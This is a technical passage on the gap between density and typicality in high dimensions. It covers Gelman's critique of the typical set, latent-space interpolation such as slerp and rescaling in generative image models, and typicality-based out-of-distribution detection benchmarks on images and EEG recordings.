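In continuous time every single path has probability zero. Mathematicians therefore compare the chances that the particle stays inside narrow tubes around different paths, as *Most Probable KAM Tori in Stochastic Hamiltonian Systems Driven by Multiplicative Noise* (2026) explains. The most probable path between two fixed points is then a straight line, according to *Most probable flows for Kunita SDEs* (2022). If the end point is free, the most probable path is again the one that stays at the start. The chance of remaining within 0.1 of the start for one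 unit of time is about 3 in 10^54, and the chance of staying equally close to a steady climb from 0 to 1 is 0.61 times that. The tube around the constant path is more probable than any other of the same width, but the particle has practically no chance of staying inside any of them.

The most probable path can mislead people who study how molecules change shape. A molecule spends nearly all its time in low-energy states and occasionally crosses a pass between two of them. *Gaussian approximations for transition paths in Brownian dynamics* (2016) reports that, over long periods, the most probable path can spend a vast amount of time at the pass. Paths are ranked by how likely a particle is to stay inside a narrow tube around them. Steep walls on either side help keep it there, so the ranking favors places with such walls, even if the particle seldom goes there.

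### Gelman's objections to the term

In 2020, Gelman questioned the term "typical set", which Stan's developers had used for years to explain why Bayesian computation does not stop at the posterior mode. Gelman agreed that the mode is unlike the samples, but objected that sets meeting the formal definition don't always have the properties described in those explanations.

Information theorists define the typical set for long sequences of draws, but Stan's users apply it to a single draw of many parameters. The two uses are equivalent if the parameters are independent and identically distributed, since one draw of ten such parameters is also a sequence of ten draws from the same distribution. Parameters in a real posterior usually depend on one another, so the theorem about sequences doesn't automatically apply to them.

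The typical set may also include the mode when the number of dimensions is too small. In Gelman's 10-dimensional Gaussian, described earlier, a typical set that covers 97% of samples includes the mode, although none of the 10,000 samples had a log-density as high as the mode's. A 50% typical set would exclude the mode, but Gelman points out that it is no use to someone who wants most of the region of integration.

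Gelman also objected to Betancourt's claim that the typical set doesn't depend on the choice of parameters because density and volume change in opposite ways. Those changes do keep probabilities the same, but membership of the set depends on density alone. Gelman's example replaces each coordinate θ_i by e^(θ_i), which subtracts the sum of the θ_i from the log-density. That sum averages zero, so the average log-density stays the same. In the original coordinates, the point with all ten coordinates equal to 1 and the point with all ten equal to −1 both have the average log-density. In the new coordinates, the first is 10 below average and the second 10 above, so a typical set of points whose log-density is within 5 of the average excludes both.

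Talking about the distribution of the log-density, as Gelman prefers, is also practical. Users can check whether a sampler's log-density has settled into its usual range, and Stan already computes it.

### The replies

In the Stan forum's discussion of *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*, Betancourt largely accepted that a typical set defined through entropy does not transform cleanly when the coordinates change. A mode has the same problem. Betancourt suggested describing concentration through expectations, which are the same in any coordinates, and added that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores the distribution and ends up where the probability mass is without ever computing a typical set.

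Users found this confusing. In a forum thread titled *HMC samples not from the posterior, but from the typical set?*, the reply was that HMC normally does sample from the posterior. Its samples lie in the typical set because nearly all samples from the posterior do.

Carpenter read Gelman's post as showing that the bounds of the typical set were wider than people had thought, but still found the idea useful for deciding where to start a sampler. In the same forum thread, Carpenter described running short Markov chains from points along an optimiser's path. Another participant corrected the interpretation of changes in log-density. If it falls, the chain started too close to the mode; if it rises, the chain started in the tail; and if it just fluctuates, the starting point is good. By 2024, Carpenter found a central interval of log-densities easier to understand than the typical set for statistical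 purposes, and had used one to measure how fast a new algorithm, Pathfinder, reached the right region, an approach close to one of Gelman's suggestions.

### A good estimate and a good example

One reader of Carpenter's 2024 post argued that a sampler placed at the mode is already at the right answer and should be left alone, and for some questions that is correct. If a posterior is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the expected squared distance between a fixed guess a and a draw is d + |a|². The best guess is therefore the centre, which is also the mode, and its expected squared error is d. Guessing a random draw instead doubles the expected squared error to 2d.

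The mode can be the best estimate and still look nothing like a draw. Someone who uses it to predict a draw's distance from the centre will answer 0, but the actual distance is about √d. Similarly, a blank grey square is the best prediction under squared error of the next picture of static, but it is a very poor example of static.

Betancourt makes a similar distinction in *Probabilistic Computation*, using bets on a basketball tournament. With no other information, the best bet on any one game is the favourite, but a tournament without upsets is very rare, like a long run of tosses in which the biased coin never lands tails. Since nobody knows which games will be upsets, any single bet on the full set of results will almost certainly lose.

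The mode also stops being the best estimate when the distribution is lopsided. An exponential waiting time with mean 1 has its mode at 0, and guessing 0 gives twice the expected squared error of guessing 1.

The distance between the posterior mode and a typical draw matters less when the posterior is narrow. With a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, the posterior usually becomes so narrow that the mode and all the plausible draws lead to the same decision. A typical draw is still the same number of standard deviations from the mode, but the standard deviations are too small to matter.

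## Interpolating between points in a Gaussian latent space

Users of image generators can see the gap between the mode and the samples. A generator turns a random latent vector, usually Gaussian, into an image. People often give it vectors calculated from other vectors, and many of these lie well inside the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate.

Much of the early work on interpolation used generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network learns to make images from random latent vectors, while a discriminator network learns to tell those images from real ones. A GAN gives no density for its images, but we know the density of the latent vectors exactly because the designer chooses their distribution.

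### Halfway between two samples

The simplest way to blend two latent vectors x₁ and x₂ is to follow the straight line (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂ as t goes from 0 to 1. If a generator of face images has learned something general about faces, the images along the line should gradually turn one face into another. White notes in *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) that researchers often use such sequences to show that a model has not simply memorised its training images, and that the sequences also provide smooth transitions in creative work.

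In 512 dimensions, a sample has a length of about √512, or 22.6. Each coordinate of the midpoint between two samples is the average of two independent Gaussian numbers, so its variance is 1/2 instead of 1. The midpoint's squared length is therefore about 256 and its length about 16. The lengths of samples have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the midpoint is about nine standard deviations shorter than a typical sample.

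| Point, in 512 dimensions | Length | Standard deviations below the usual length | Log-density above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 22.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter of the way between two samples | 17.9 | 6.7 | 96 |
| Midpoint of two samples | 16.0 | 9.4 | 128 |
| Average of four samples | 11.3 | 16 | 192 |
| Average of 25 samples | 4.5 | 26 | 246 |
| Mode | 0 | 32 | 256 |

The midpoint has about 4 × 10^55 times the density of a usual sample. A density threshold accepts every point in the table and gives the later rows better scores, while a typical set with any useful margin accepts only the random sample.

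Television static behaves the same way. Averaging two pictures of static gives one with 29% less contrast, and the average gets closer to the blank grey square as more pictures are added.

### The spherical path

Ken Shoemake, a computer graphics researcher, faced a similar geometric problem in 1985. His *Animating rotation with quaternion curves* represents the rotations of objects and cameras as quaternions, which have four coordinates. The quaternions best suited to animation lie on a sphere, so the paper constructs curves that stay on it.

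White adapted a formula from this work to latent vectors. Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, replaces the weights 1 − t and t with ratios of sines, where θ is the angle between the two vectors:

slerp(x₁, x₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ]·x₁ + [sin(tθ)/sin θ]·x₂

In 512 dimensions, two independent samples are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular. When θ is 90°, the formula becomes cos(90°·t)·x₁ + sin(90°·t)·x₂, the same curve that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo follows on a standard Gaussian. At the midpoint both weights are 0.71, instead of the 0.5 used in linear interpolation, which keeps the length at 22.6.

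White's evidence was entirely visual. The paper shows rows of GAN images generated along a straight path and a slerp path between the same endpoints, and the images in the middle of the straight paths are weak. White doesn't score the images or count how often each method fails.

The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár popularised the geometric explanation in a 2017 blog post, *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*. The title compares the Gaussian shell to the film of a bubble, because a straight line between two points on the film passes through the inside. Huszár illustrated this by blending two images of static along a straight line, which produced fainter images. He first recommended weighting the endpoints by √p and √(1 − p), but readers pointed out that this works only when the endpoints are nearly perpendicular, and he added a correction suggesting slerp as more robust.

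### Measuring the damage

Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, supplied the measurements that White's paper lacked. They used the Inception score, which is high when a classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary across images. Each score in the table is based on 50,000 images:

| Training images | Latent distribution | Random samples | Straight-line midpoint | Plain average of four | Slerp midpoint |
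|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Gaussian | 7.90 | 7.12 | 5.84 | 7.89 |
| Faces | Gaussian | 2.05 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| Bedrooms | Uniform | 3.90 | 3.57 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Icons | Uniform | 3.70 | 3.56 | 3.45 | 3.68 |

The last two generators, like the one in White's pictures, received vectors spread uniformly over a cube. The midpoints' lengths can explain why they gave worse images, but a change in density can't, because every point in the cube has the same density. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides from −1 to 1, samples have a length of about 5.8, and midpoints are about 6.5 standard deviations shorter.

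A lower score did not always mean visibly worse images. The score for faces fell by 17% at the midpoint, but Agustsson and colleagues found the faces virtually indistinguishable when viewed side by side. They suggest that a generator sometimes generalises well enough for the mismatch not to matter.

In *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) tried the harder case of interpolating between points on opposite sides of the centre, where the straight path runs through the mode. Their face generator produced what they call garbage there, and the discriminator's rating fell sharply. The pictures were satisfactory when the latent space had few dimensions, but quickly got worse as the number of dimensions grew.

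Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (*Distribution-Interpolation Trade Off in Generative Models*, 2019) repeated this experiment and concluded that the garbage images might come from stopping training too early. After longer training, points near the mode produced a sensible "median face". They still considered the path uninformative, because every path between opposite points passed through the same bland face instead of changing one person's features into another's.

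### Matching the whole distribution

Slerp preserves the average length but reduces the spread of lengths. A slerp midpoint's length is roughly the average of its endpoints' lengths, and this averaging lowers the standard deviation from about 0.7 to about 0.5.

Agustsson and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest adjustment that would give a blended vector exactly the distribution of a sample. When the coordinates are independent, the adjustment replaces each coordinate y with

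F_Z⁻¹(F_Y(y))

where F_Y(y) is the probability that a blended coordinate is below y, and F_Z is the same function for the original latent distribution. For example, if the latent coordinates are uniform between −1 and 1, a midpoint coordinate has an 87.5% chance of being below 0.5. A uniform coordinate has the same chance of being below 0.75, so 0.5 becomes 0.75.

For a Gaussian with mean 0, the adjustment divides the blend by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The adjustment gave almost the same Inception scores as slerp, so slerp's narrower spread of lengths does not seem to matter in practice.

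Unlike slerp, the adjustment also has the weakness of assuming that the endpoints are independent. Leśniak and colleagues point out that if both endpoints are the same vector, the path should stay there, but the adjusted path moves away and comes back. In 512 dimensions, its midpoint would have a length of 32.

### Changing the distribution or the meaning of distance

Kilcher and colleagues kept straight lines and changed the latent distribution instead, because they argued that slerp paths are long and often pass through images unrelated to either endpoint. They trained generators on vectors whose squared length follows a gamma distribution that does not depend on the number of dimensions, which puts many more samples near the centre. Straight paths through the centre then gave smooth transitions between faces.

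Even this distribution changes somewhat under averaging, and Leśniak and colleagues proved that every distribution with a finite mean does so unless it is concentrated at a single point. If the midpoint of two independent samples has the same distribution as one sample, then so does the average of four samples, eight samples, and so on. These averages approach the mean by the law of large numbers, so the distribution must be concentrated there.

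The proof does not apply to the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), because this distribution has no mean. The average of independent Cauchy samples has the same distribution as the samples themselves. But the Cauchy distribution produces extreme values so often that some latent vectors are very long, and the generator that Leśniak and colleagues trained on it sometimes failed on these vectors. *Non-Parametric Priors For Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) makes the same criticism and uses numerical optimisation to find a distribution close to that of the midpoints between its samples.

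Leśniak and colleagues also proved that slerp exactly preserves a uniform distribution on a sphere. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) uses slerp in a spherical latent space and shows fairly smooth transitions between the depth maps of two scenes.

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, measure distance through the generator. If J is the matrix of the generator's derivatives, a latent path z(t) has length

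∫ |J(z(t))·z′(t)| dt

so a stretch of the path counts as long when the picture changes a lot along it. The shortest path by this measure is called a geodesic. It is designed to give a good transition, whereas slerp is designed to keep vectors close to the latent distribution. Leśniak and colleagues recommend the geodesic approach for studying what a model has learned, after first checking with a distribution-preserving path that its training succeeded.

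*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that geodesics and straight lines can also be close together in variational autoencoders trained on faces and house numbers, and suggests that this may explain why moving through their latent spaces gives plausible pictures. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (Palma, Rybakov and colleagues, 2025) cautions that straight lines may not follow geodesics unless training enforces it, and adds this enforcement to the training of models of gene activity in single cells.

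### Averaging many latent vectors

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, extended the rescaling approach to recent diffusion and flow-matching models. (A flow-matching model also turns noise into images, using a learned differential equation.) Suppose y is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian vectors with mean μ and covariance Σ. If α is the sum of the weights and β the sum of their squares, then y has mean αμ and covariance βΣ. The corrected vector

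z = (1 − α/√β)·μ + y/√β

has mean μ and covariance Σ again. When μ is zero, this is the rescaling that Agustsson and colleagues had already given. For a plain average of K vectors, β is 1/K, so the correction multiplies the average by √K.

Slerp is awkward for averaging more than two vectors because its formula takes only two. We can average four vectors by blending two pairs halfway and then blending the results halfway, which gives every vector equal weight. With three perpendicular vectors, going halfway from the first to the second and then a third of the way to the third gives weights of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50, so the result depends on the order. Bodin and colleagues say slerp is hard to extend beyond interpolation, and they left it out of their tests on averages.

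Those tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model with 36,864 latent dimensions. Bodin and colleagues took photographs from 50 classes and ran the generation process backwards to find a latent vector for each photograph. They then blended vectors from the same class, in pairs or in groups of 3 to 25. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the class in the resulting images, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the images are from real ones, so a lower FID is better.

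| Method | Pairs: class recognised | Pairs: FID | Groups: class recognised | Groups: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or plain average | 3.9% | 199 | 0.3% | 310 |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Numerical search for likely lengths | 62.1% | 46.0 | 44.0% | 93.0 |
| Plain average rescaled to the most likely length | Not tested | Not tested | 44.6% | 88.4 |
| Bodin and colleagues' formula | 67.4% | 38.9 | 46.3% | 87.7 |

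Restoring the length accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But images generated from averages of 10 or 25 vectors were often blurry or distorted with every method, so a suitable length does not guarantee a good image.

The formula can also turn a few latent vectors into a low-dimensional space of images. Five pictures of sports cars gave a five-dimensional space in which different positions produced different cars. Without the correction, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the flow-matching model Stable Diffusion 3 each produced images that looked the same everywhere on the grid, and those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not show a car.

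### When a typical density is not enough

These results count against Bishop's reason for using density, that a network's output is poorly constrained where the density is low. In 512 dimensions, the midpoint of two samples is denser than practically any vector the generator saw in training. It is also closer to an unrelated sample (about 28 away) than two samples are to each other (32). Yet the generator was not trained on vectors of that length. An inaccurate density model can't explain the results either, since the latent density is exact. Moving to a denser point usually made the picture worse, though the median face shows that some generators still work at such points.

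The typical set correctly excludes Gaussian midpoints, but it also includes some vectors that don't produce realistic images. Bodin and colleagues gave both Stable Diffusion models a vector with the most likely length and all its coordinates equal. Its density was typical of real samples, but neither model produced a realistic image from it. Rescaling an ordinary random vector to the same length did not make the images worse, so the pattern of the coordinates caused the failure.

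They then compared several statistical tests on nine kinds of faulty vector, including the mode, the constant vector, and samples with some coordinates repeated or enlarged. Density could not separate the faulty vectors from real samples, and length missed most of them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the coordinates have the right spread of values, detected all nine kinds.

Many latent vectors recovered from photographs reproduced their original photograph well but failed the same test, and blending them often gave poor images. Discarding these vectors avoided many of the bad blends. However, the test would still accept a sorted sample, like the gradient made from static, and none of the nine faulty kinds was of this type.

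## Typicality tests for deep generative models

The density of a Gaussian latent vector is known exactly, but a detector for photographs has to rely on a density learned from examples. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a density can reveal unfamiliar images. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The model gave the house numbers higher likelihood than its training images.

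The reported likelihoods are in bits per dimension, which is an image's negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The training photographs | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 2.389 |
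| CIFAR-10 photographs | Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |
| Clothing | New pictures of clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between new photographs and house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Based on average log-likelihoods, a house number has about 10^994 times the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

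Other kinds of model behaved the same way, including another flow, an autoregressive model (PixelCNN) and a variational autoencoder. Glow also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than its training images when it was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, or ImageNet, a large, varied collection of photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout training. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher likelihoods than house numbers.

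### Testing a batch of inputs

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers lie where the model's density is high but outside its typical set. They pointed out that the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though house numbers get the higher likelihood. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) disputes this explanation. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues based on the explanation can work whether or not it is right, because the test only requires anomalies to have unusual likelihoods.

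The test takes a batch of M inputs and decides whether they all came from the training distribution:

1. Train a model and average the surprise of all the training examples. This average, Ĥ, serves as the estimate of the entropy.
2. Set aside some normal data that the model has not seen. Draw 50 batches of M inputs from it, with replacement, and calculate |average surprise − Ĥ| for each batch.
3. Take the 99th percentile of these 50 values as the margin ε.
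4. Flag a new batch x₁, …, x_M if

|(1/M) · [−log p(x₁) − … − log p(x_M)] − Ĥ| > ε

This repeated drawing from the same data is called bootstrapping. Step 2 must use data the model was not trained on, because a model usually assigns slightly higher likelihood to its own training examples, as the table above shows. With only 50 batches, the 99th percentile falls between the two largest values, so the expected false-alarm rate is nearer 3% than the intended 1%. The measured rates were 1% for CIFAR-10 and between 1% and 5% for clothing.

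Step 1 departs from the definition of the typical set by using the training data to estimate the model's entropy, which is its average surprise over its own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried using generated samples, but this worked much worse. With Glow trained on clothing, the test flagged none of the batches of ten pictures of letters, compared with 69% when they used the training data. The generated samples had more widely spread likelihoods. The two versions would agree if the model were exact, but with a real model, the training-data version tests whether new images are about as likely as the training images, not whether they are typical of the model.

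The next table gives the share of batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow. The last column is for a variant, described below, that uses only the length of the latent vector.

| Trained on | Batches of | Size 2 | Size 10 | Size 25 | Latent length only, size 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
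| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% | 57% |

A one-sided density threshold would miss the house numbers in the first row at any batch size because their likelihoods are too high. The typicality test has trouble when the likelihoods are too similar to those of normal data. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 similar photographs from CIFAR-100. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the test failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs because their average likelihoods were even closer to Ĥ than those of new faces, so any margin that accepted the faces would also have accepted the photographs.

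The choice of model can affect the test's results as much as the choice of data. With clothing as the normal data and letters as the anomalies, the test flagged 99% of pairs of letters when it used a variational autoencoder, but only 1% of batches of 25 when it used PixelCNN. Another test, which compares how PixelCNN's log-likelihood changes with each pixel, flagged every batch of ten, so PixelCNN had learned a difference between letters and clothing that the likelihood alone doesn't capture.

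### Why a single input is harder

Most users need to judge one input at a time, but a difference in mean surprise between normal images and anomalies is easier to detect in a batch. If the surprise of normal images has standard deviation σ, the average over M independent normal images has standard deviation σ/√M. The difference in means doesn't depend on M, so measured in these smaller standard deviations it grows in proportion to √M.

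A rough calculation shows how much batching helps. It assumes that surprises are Gaussian with the same σ for both kinds of image, and that the average for house numbers is 1.7σ below the average for CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test would flag 19% of single house numbers, 43% of pairs and 99.7% of batches of ten. The last two figures are close to the 42% and 100% that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

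By the same calculation, the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is only about 0.14σ, so detecting 90% of batches would require about 740 images per batch.

The batch also has to come from a single source. If one image in a batch of ten is a house number and the rest are normal, the average shifts by only 0.17σ and the test flags about 2% of such batches, barely more than its false-alarm rate. So the batch test is suited to detecting that a camera has been moved to a new site, for example, but not to finding an occasional cracked bottle.

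Normal photographs also vary widely in likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied the typicality test to single images, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and images of house numbers as anomalies. The images with the most anomalous scores were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, because their likelihoods were even further above average than those of the house numbers.

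### Length and correlation in the latent space

A flow offers a way around this problem because it turns each image into a latent vector that should look like a Gaussian sample. The simplest check is whether the vector lies on the Gaussian shell. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) ran this check, called the annulus test, with Glow, whose latent vectors have 3,072 coordinates. They scored each image by the distance between its vector and the sphere of radius √3,072, or about 55.4.

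With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the annulus test raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.075 for plain likelihood to 0.744. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.229 on celebrity faces and from 0.938 to 0.123 on ImageNet photographs, both much worse than the 0.5 that guessing gives.

The reason is that the normal images weren't on the shell. Choi and colleagues found that the average lengths for CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces ranged from 42 to 54. The lengths of true Gaussian samples have a standard deviation of only 0.7, so even an average of 54 is about two standard deviations short. An anomaly that lands closer to the shell than normal images do therefore gets a better score.

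Nalisnick and colleagues tried to fix this by setting the margin from held-out normal data, as in their own test. The modified version still flagged only 9%, 19% and 35% of house-number batches of sizes 2, 10 and 25, but it flagged 87% of pairs of ImageNet photographs, compared with 64% for the typicality test. One weakness is that the latent length omits the volume correction in a flow's likelihood. In the 2018 experiments, that correction accounted for the house numbers' high likelihood under the ordinary version of Glow.

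Choi and colleagues recommended another score, which is not based on typicality. It averages the log-likelihood over five separately trained models and subtracts the variance, to penalise images on which the models disagree. They reported an AUROC of 1.00 on house numbers and 0.997 on faces, which surprised them because the score is still highest at the centre of a Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result, and Bomatter and colleagues got only 0.332 and 0.450 with newer models, whose likelihoods varied no more on house numbers than on normal images.

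Length also says nothing about the order of the coordinates. In 2020, Ziyu Wang and colleagues proposed a white-noise test, which checks whether the numbers left over after a model has encoded an image are correlated with their neighbours. If the model is right and the image is normal, they should not be. For n numbers, a standard way to do this is to calculate

Q = n · (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

where ρ_k is the correlation between numbers k places apart. For white noise, each term n·ρ_k² averages about 1. This test catches the smooth gradient made by sorting a sample of static. Its neighbouring values are almost identical, so ρ₁ is close to 1 and the first term alone is about 3,000. A white-noise test ignores the overall scale of the numbers, though, so it can't detect static with too little contrast.

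### The density of the log-density

The typicality test uses only the distance from the average surprise, so it works poorly when normal data has several common levels of surprise. In the earlier example of dog and cat breeds, no animal had a surprise near the average of 5.3 nats.

Density-of-states estimation (DoSE), which Warren Morningstar and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this by learning which values are common. In the version for flows that Bomatter and colleagues describe, DoSE calculates three numbers for every training image: the log-likelihood, the log-density of the latent vector, and the volume correction. It then fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each number. To score a new image, it calculates the same three numbers, finds the height of each curve at the corresponding number, and adds the logarithms of those heights. In the dogs and cats example, the curve for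 log-likelihood would have two peaks, so both animals would pass, but an input with a surprise of 5.3 would not.

Like a typical-set test, DoSE rejects an image with a very high likelihood if few training images had a similar likelihood. It does this by applying a density threshold to three summary numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values. In so few dimensions, the high-density region and the typical set are nearly the same.

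DoSE often improves only slightly on the typicality test. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments on single images, it raised the AUROC from 0.790 to 0.802 when CIFAR-10 was normal and house numbers were the anomalies, but from 0.656 to 0.776 when faces were normal instead.

### Comparing slope and curvature

Diffusion models make it expensive to calculate a likelihood, but they directly learn the gradient of the log-density, known as the score. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (October 2025), in *SCOPED*, used it to test typicality without a likelihood. Their statistic is

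T(x) = |s(x)|² / κ(x)

where s is the gradient of log p, and κ is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p, one for each coordinate. For a standard Gaussian, the gradient is −x and κ is d, so T = r²/d. This is about 1 on the shell and 0 at the mode.

For other distributions, the numerator and denominator have the same average over samples. This is because the second derivative of log p along a coordinate is p″/p − (p′/p)². The average of p″/p over samples is the integral of p″, which is zero for a smooth density that vanishes at infinity, and the remaining terms sum to −|s|² over the coordinates. But T need not be close to 1 for each sample. Barkley and colleagues found that its usual value depended on the dataset and model, so they fitted a curve to the values for normal data, as DoSE does. They did this at two noise levels, one that preserves fine detail and one that blurs it, and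 used the more anomalous result.

The calculation takes about as much computation as four runs of the network, compared with 1,000 for a diffusion model's likelihood. Over nine pairs of image datasets, SCOPED had an average AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.652 for diffusion likelihood, 0.832 for the typicality test and 0.928 for DoSE, all earlier methods. SCOPED beat the typicality test on average but scored lower on the original problem of house numbers against CIFAR-10, with 0.814 to typicality's 0.870. With CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, SCOPED scored 0.477, and typicality and DoSE were not much better, at 0.548 and 0.571.

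Barkley and colleagues copied the figures for earlier methods from a 2024 paper, and the underlying models differ, so small differences in score mean little. Even large ones can be misleading. DoSE scored 0.995 for faces against CIFAR-10 in their table but 0.432 in experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, who shrank the faces. Resizing may partly explain the gap, because the face photographs are larger than the CIFAR-10 images. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk. Enlarging blurs images, and a detector can succeed by responding to the blur.

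### Treating one image as a batch

If a flow is accurate, the latent vector of a normal image consists of thousands of independent Gaussian numbers, so a single image provides a large sample to test. SITN, a method by Bomatter and colleagues, runs two tests on this sample. The Anderson–Darling test compares the distribution of the numbers with a Gaussian. The white-noise test uses the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the numbers vary at each frequency. For white noise, the standard deviation of the spectrum equals its mean, and a repeating pattern makes the standard deviation larger. SITN converts each result to a percentile among held-out normal images and uses the higher of the two as its score.

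Unlike most earlier comparisons, theirs used the same flow for all the methods. The table gives the AUROC for single images:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
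| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10, average of 19 kinds | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The likelihood threshold beats the typicality test by small margins on four of the six pairs, but loses badly on the two where the anomalies are house numbers. Someone who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect would therefore do better with the typicality test.

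The results on corrupted photographs follow a similar pattern. Noise lowers the likelihood, so a likelihood threshold detected it almost perfectly, and SITN did slightly worse. Blurring or reducing the contrast raises the likelihood. On photographs with altered contrast, the likelihood threshold scored 0.19, SITN 0.60, typicality 0.69 and DoSE 0.70. SITN did far better than the others on photographs damaged by JPEG compression, scoring 0.97 against 0.65 for DoSE and about 0.45 for both typicality and the likelihood threshold.

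SITN can also flag normal photographs with plain backgrounds, because the flow often fails to turn a large patch of constant colour into Gaussian noise and leaves a visible patch in the latent vector. Users can still set the overall false-alarm rate from held-out normal data, but some of the false alarms will be ordinary pictures with a lot of empty sky.

### A test on brain recordings

The same four scores were compared on a different kind of data in August 2026. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a flow on two-second recordings from a hospital dataset called TUAB, then altered new recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic. Each AUROC below is the average over three versions of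 the fault:

| Fault | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate, which makes the signal look smoother | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Electrodes in the wrong order | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Voltages measured against a different reference | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Slow waves filtered out | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Fast waves filtered out | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

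SITN had the highest AUROC for all 15 versions. Two of its three inventors ran this benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. On a second dataset, CAUEEG, DoSE beat SITN for six of the 15 versions: all three changes of reference, the two more severe reorderings of the electrodes, and the strongest removal of fast waves. SITN still had the highest average AUROC, 0.91, compared with 0.84 for DoSE, 0.74 for typicality and 0.51 for likelihood.

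On both datasets, the likelihood threshold outperformed the typicality test on every fault that tended to lower the likelihood and did worse on every fault that tended to raise it. The most extreme case was a filter that removed all frequencies above 15 Hz. On TUAB, the typicality test scored 0.975 on this fault, while the likelihood threshold scored 0.016, meaning it almost always rated the damaged recording as more normal than an intact one.

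The recordings with the highest likelihood had completely flat channels, like the trace of an electrode that records nothing. They are the EEG counterpart of the blank grey square, except that they came from the hospital's own data.

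## Why generative models give unfamiliar data high likelihood

The typicality test can detect images of house numbers even if nobody knows why Glow gave them higher likelihoods than the photographs in CIFAR-10, but the cause affects what to try next. If house numbers lie where the density of such photographs is high, even a perfect model would give them higher likelihoods, and better training would never make a density threshold work. If Glow estimated the density wrongly, a better model might make the threshold work. Some researchers prefer another explanation, that house numbers get high likelihoods because they vary much less than photographs.

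### The model's density and the true density

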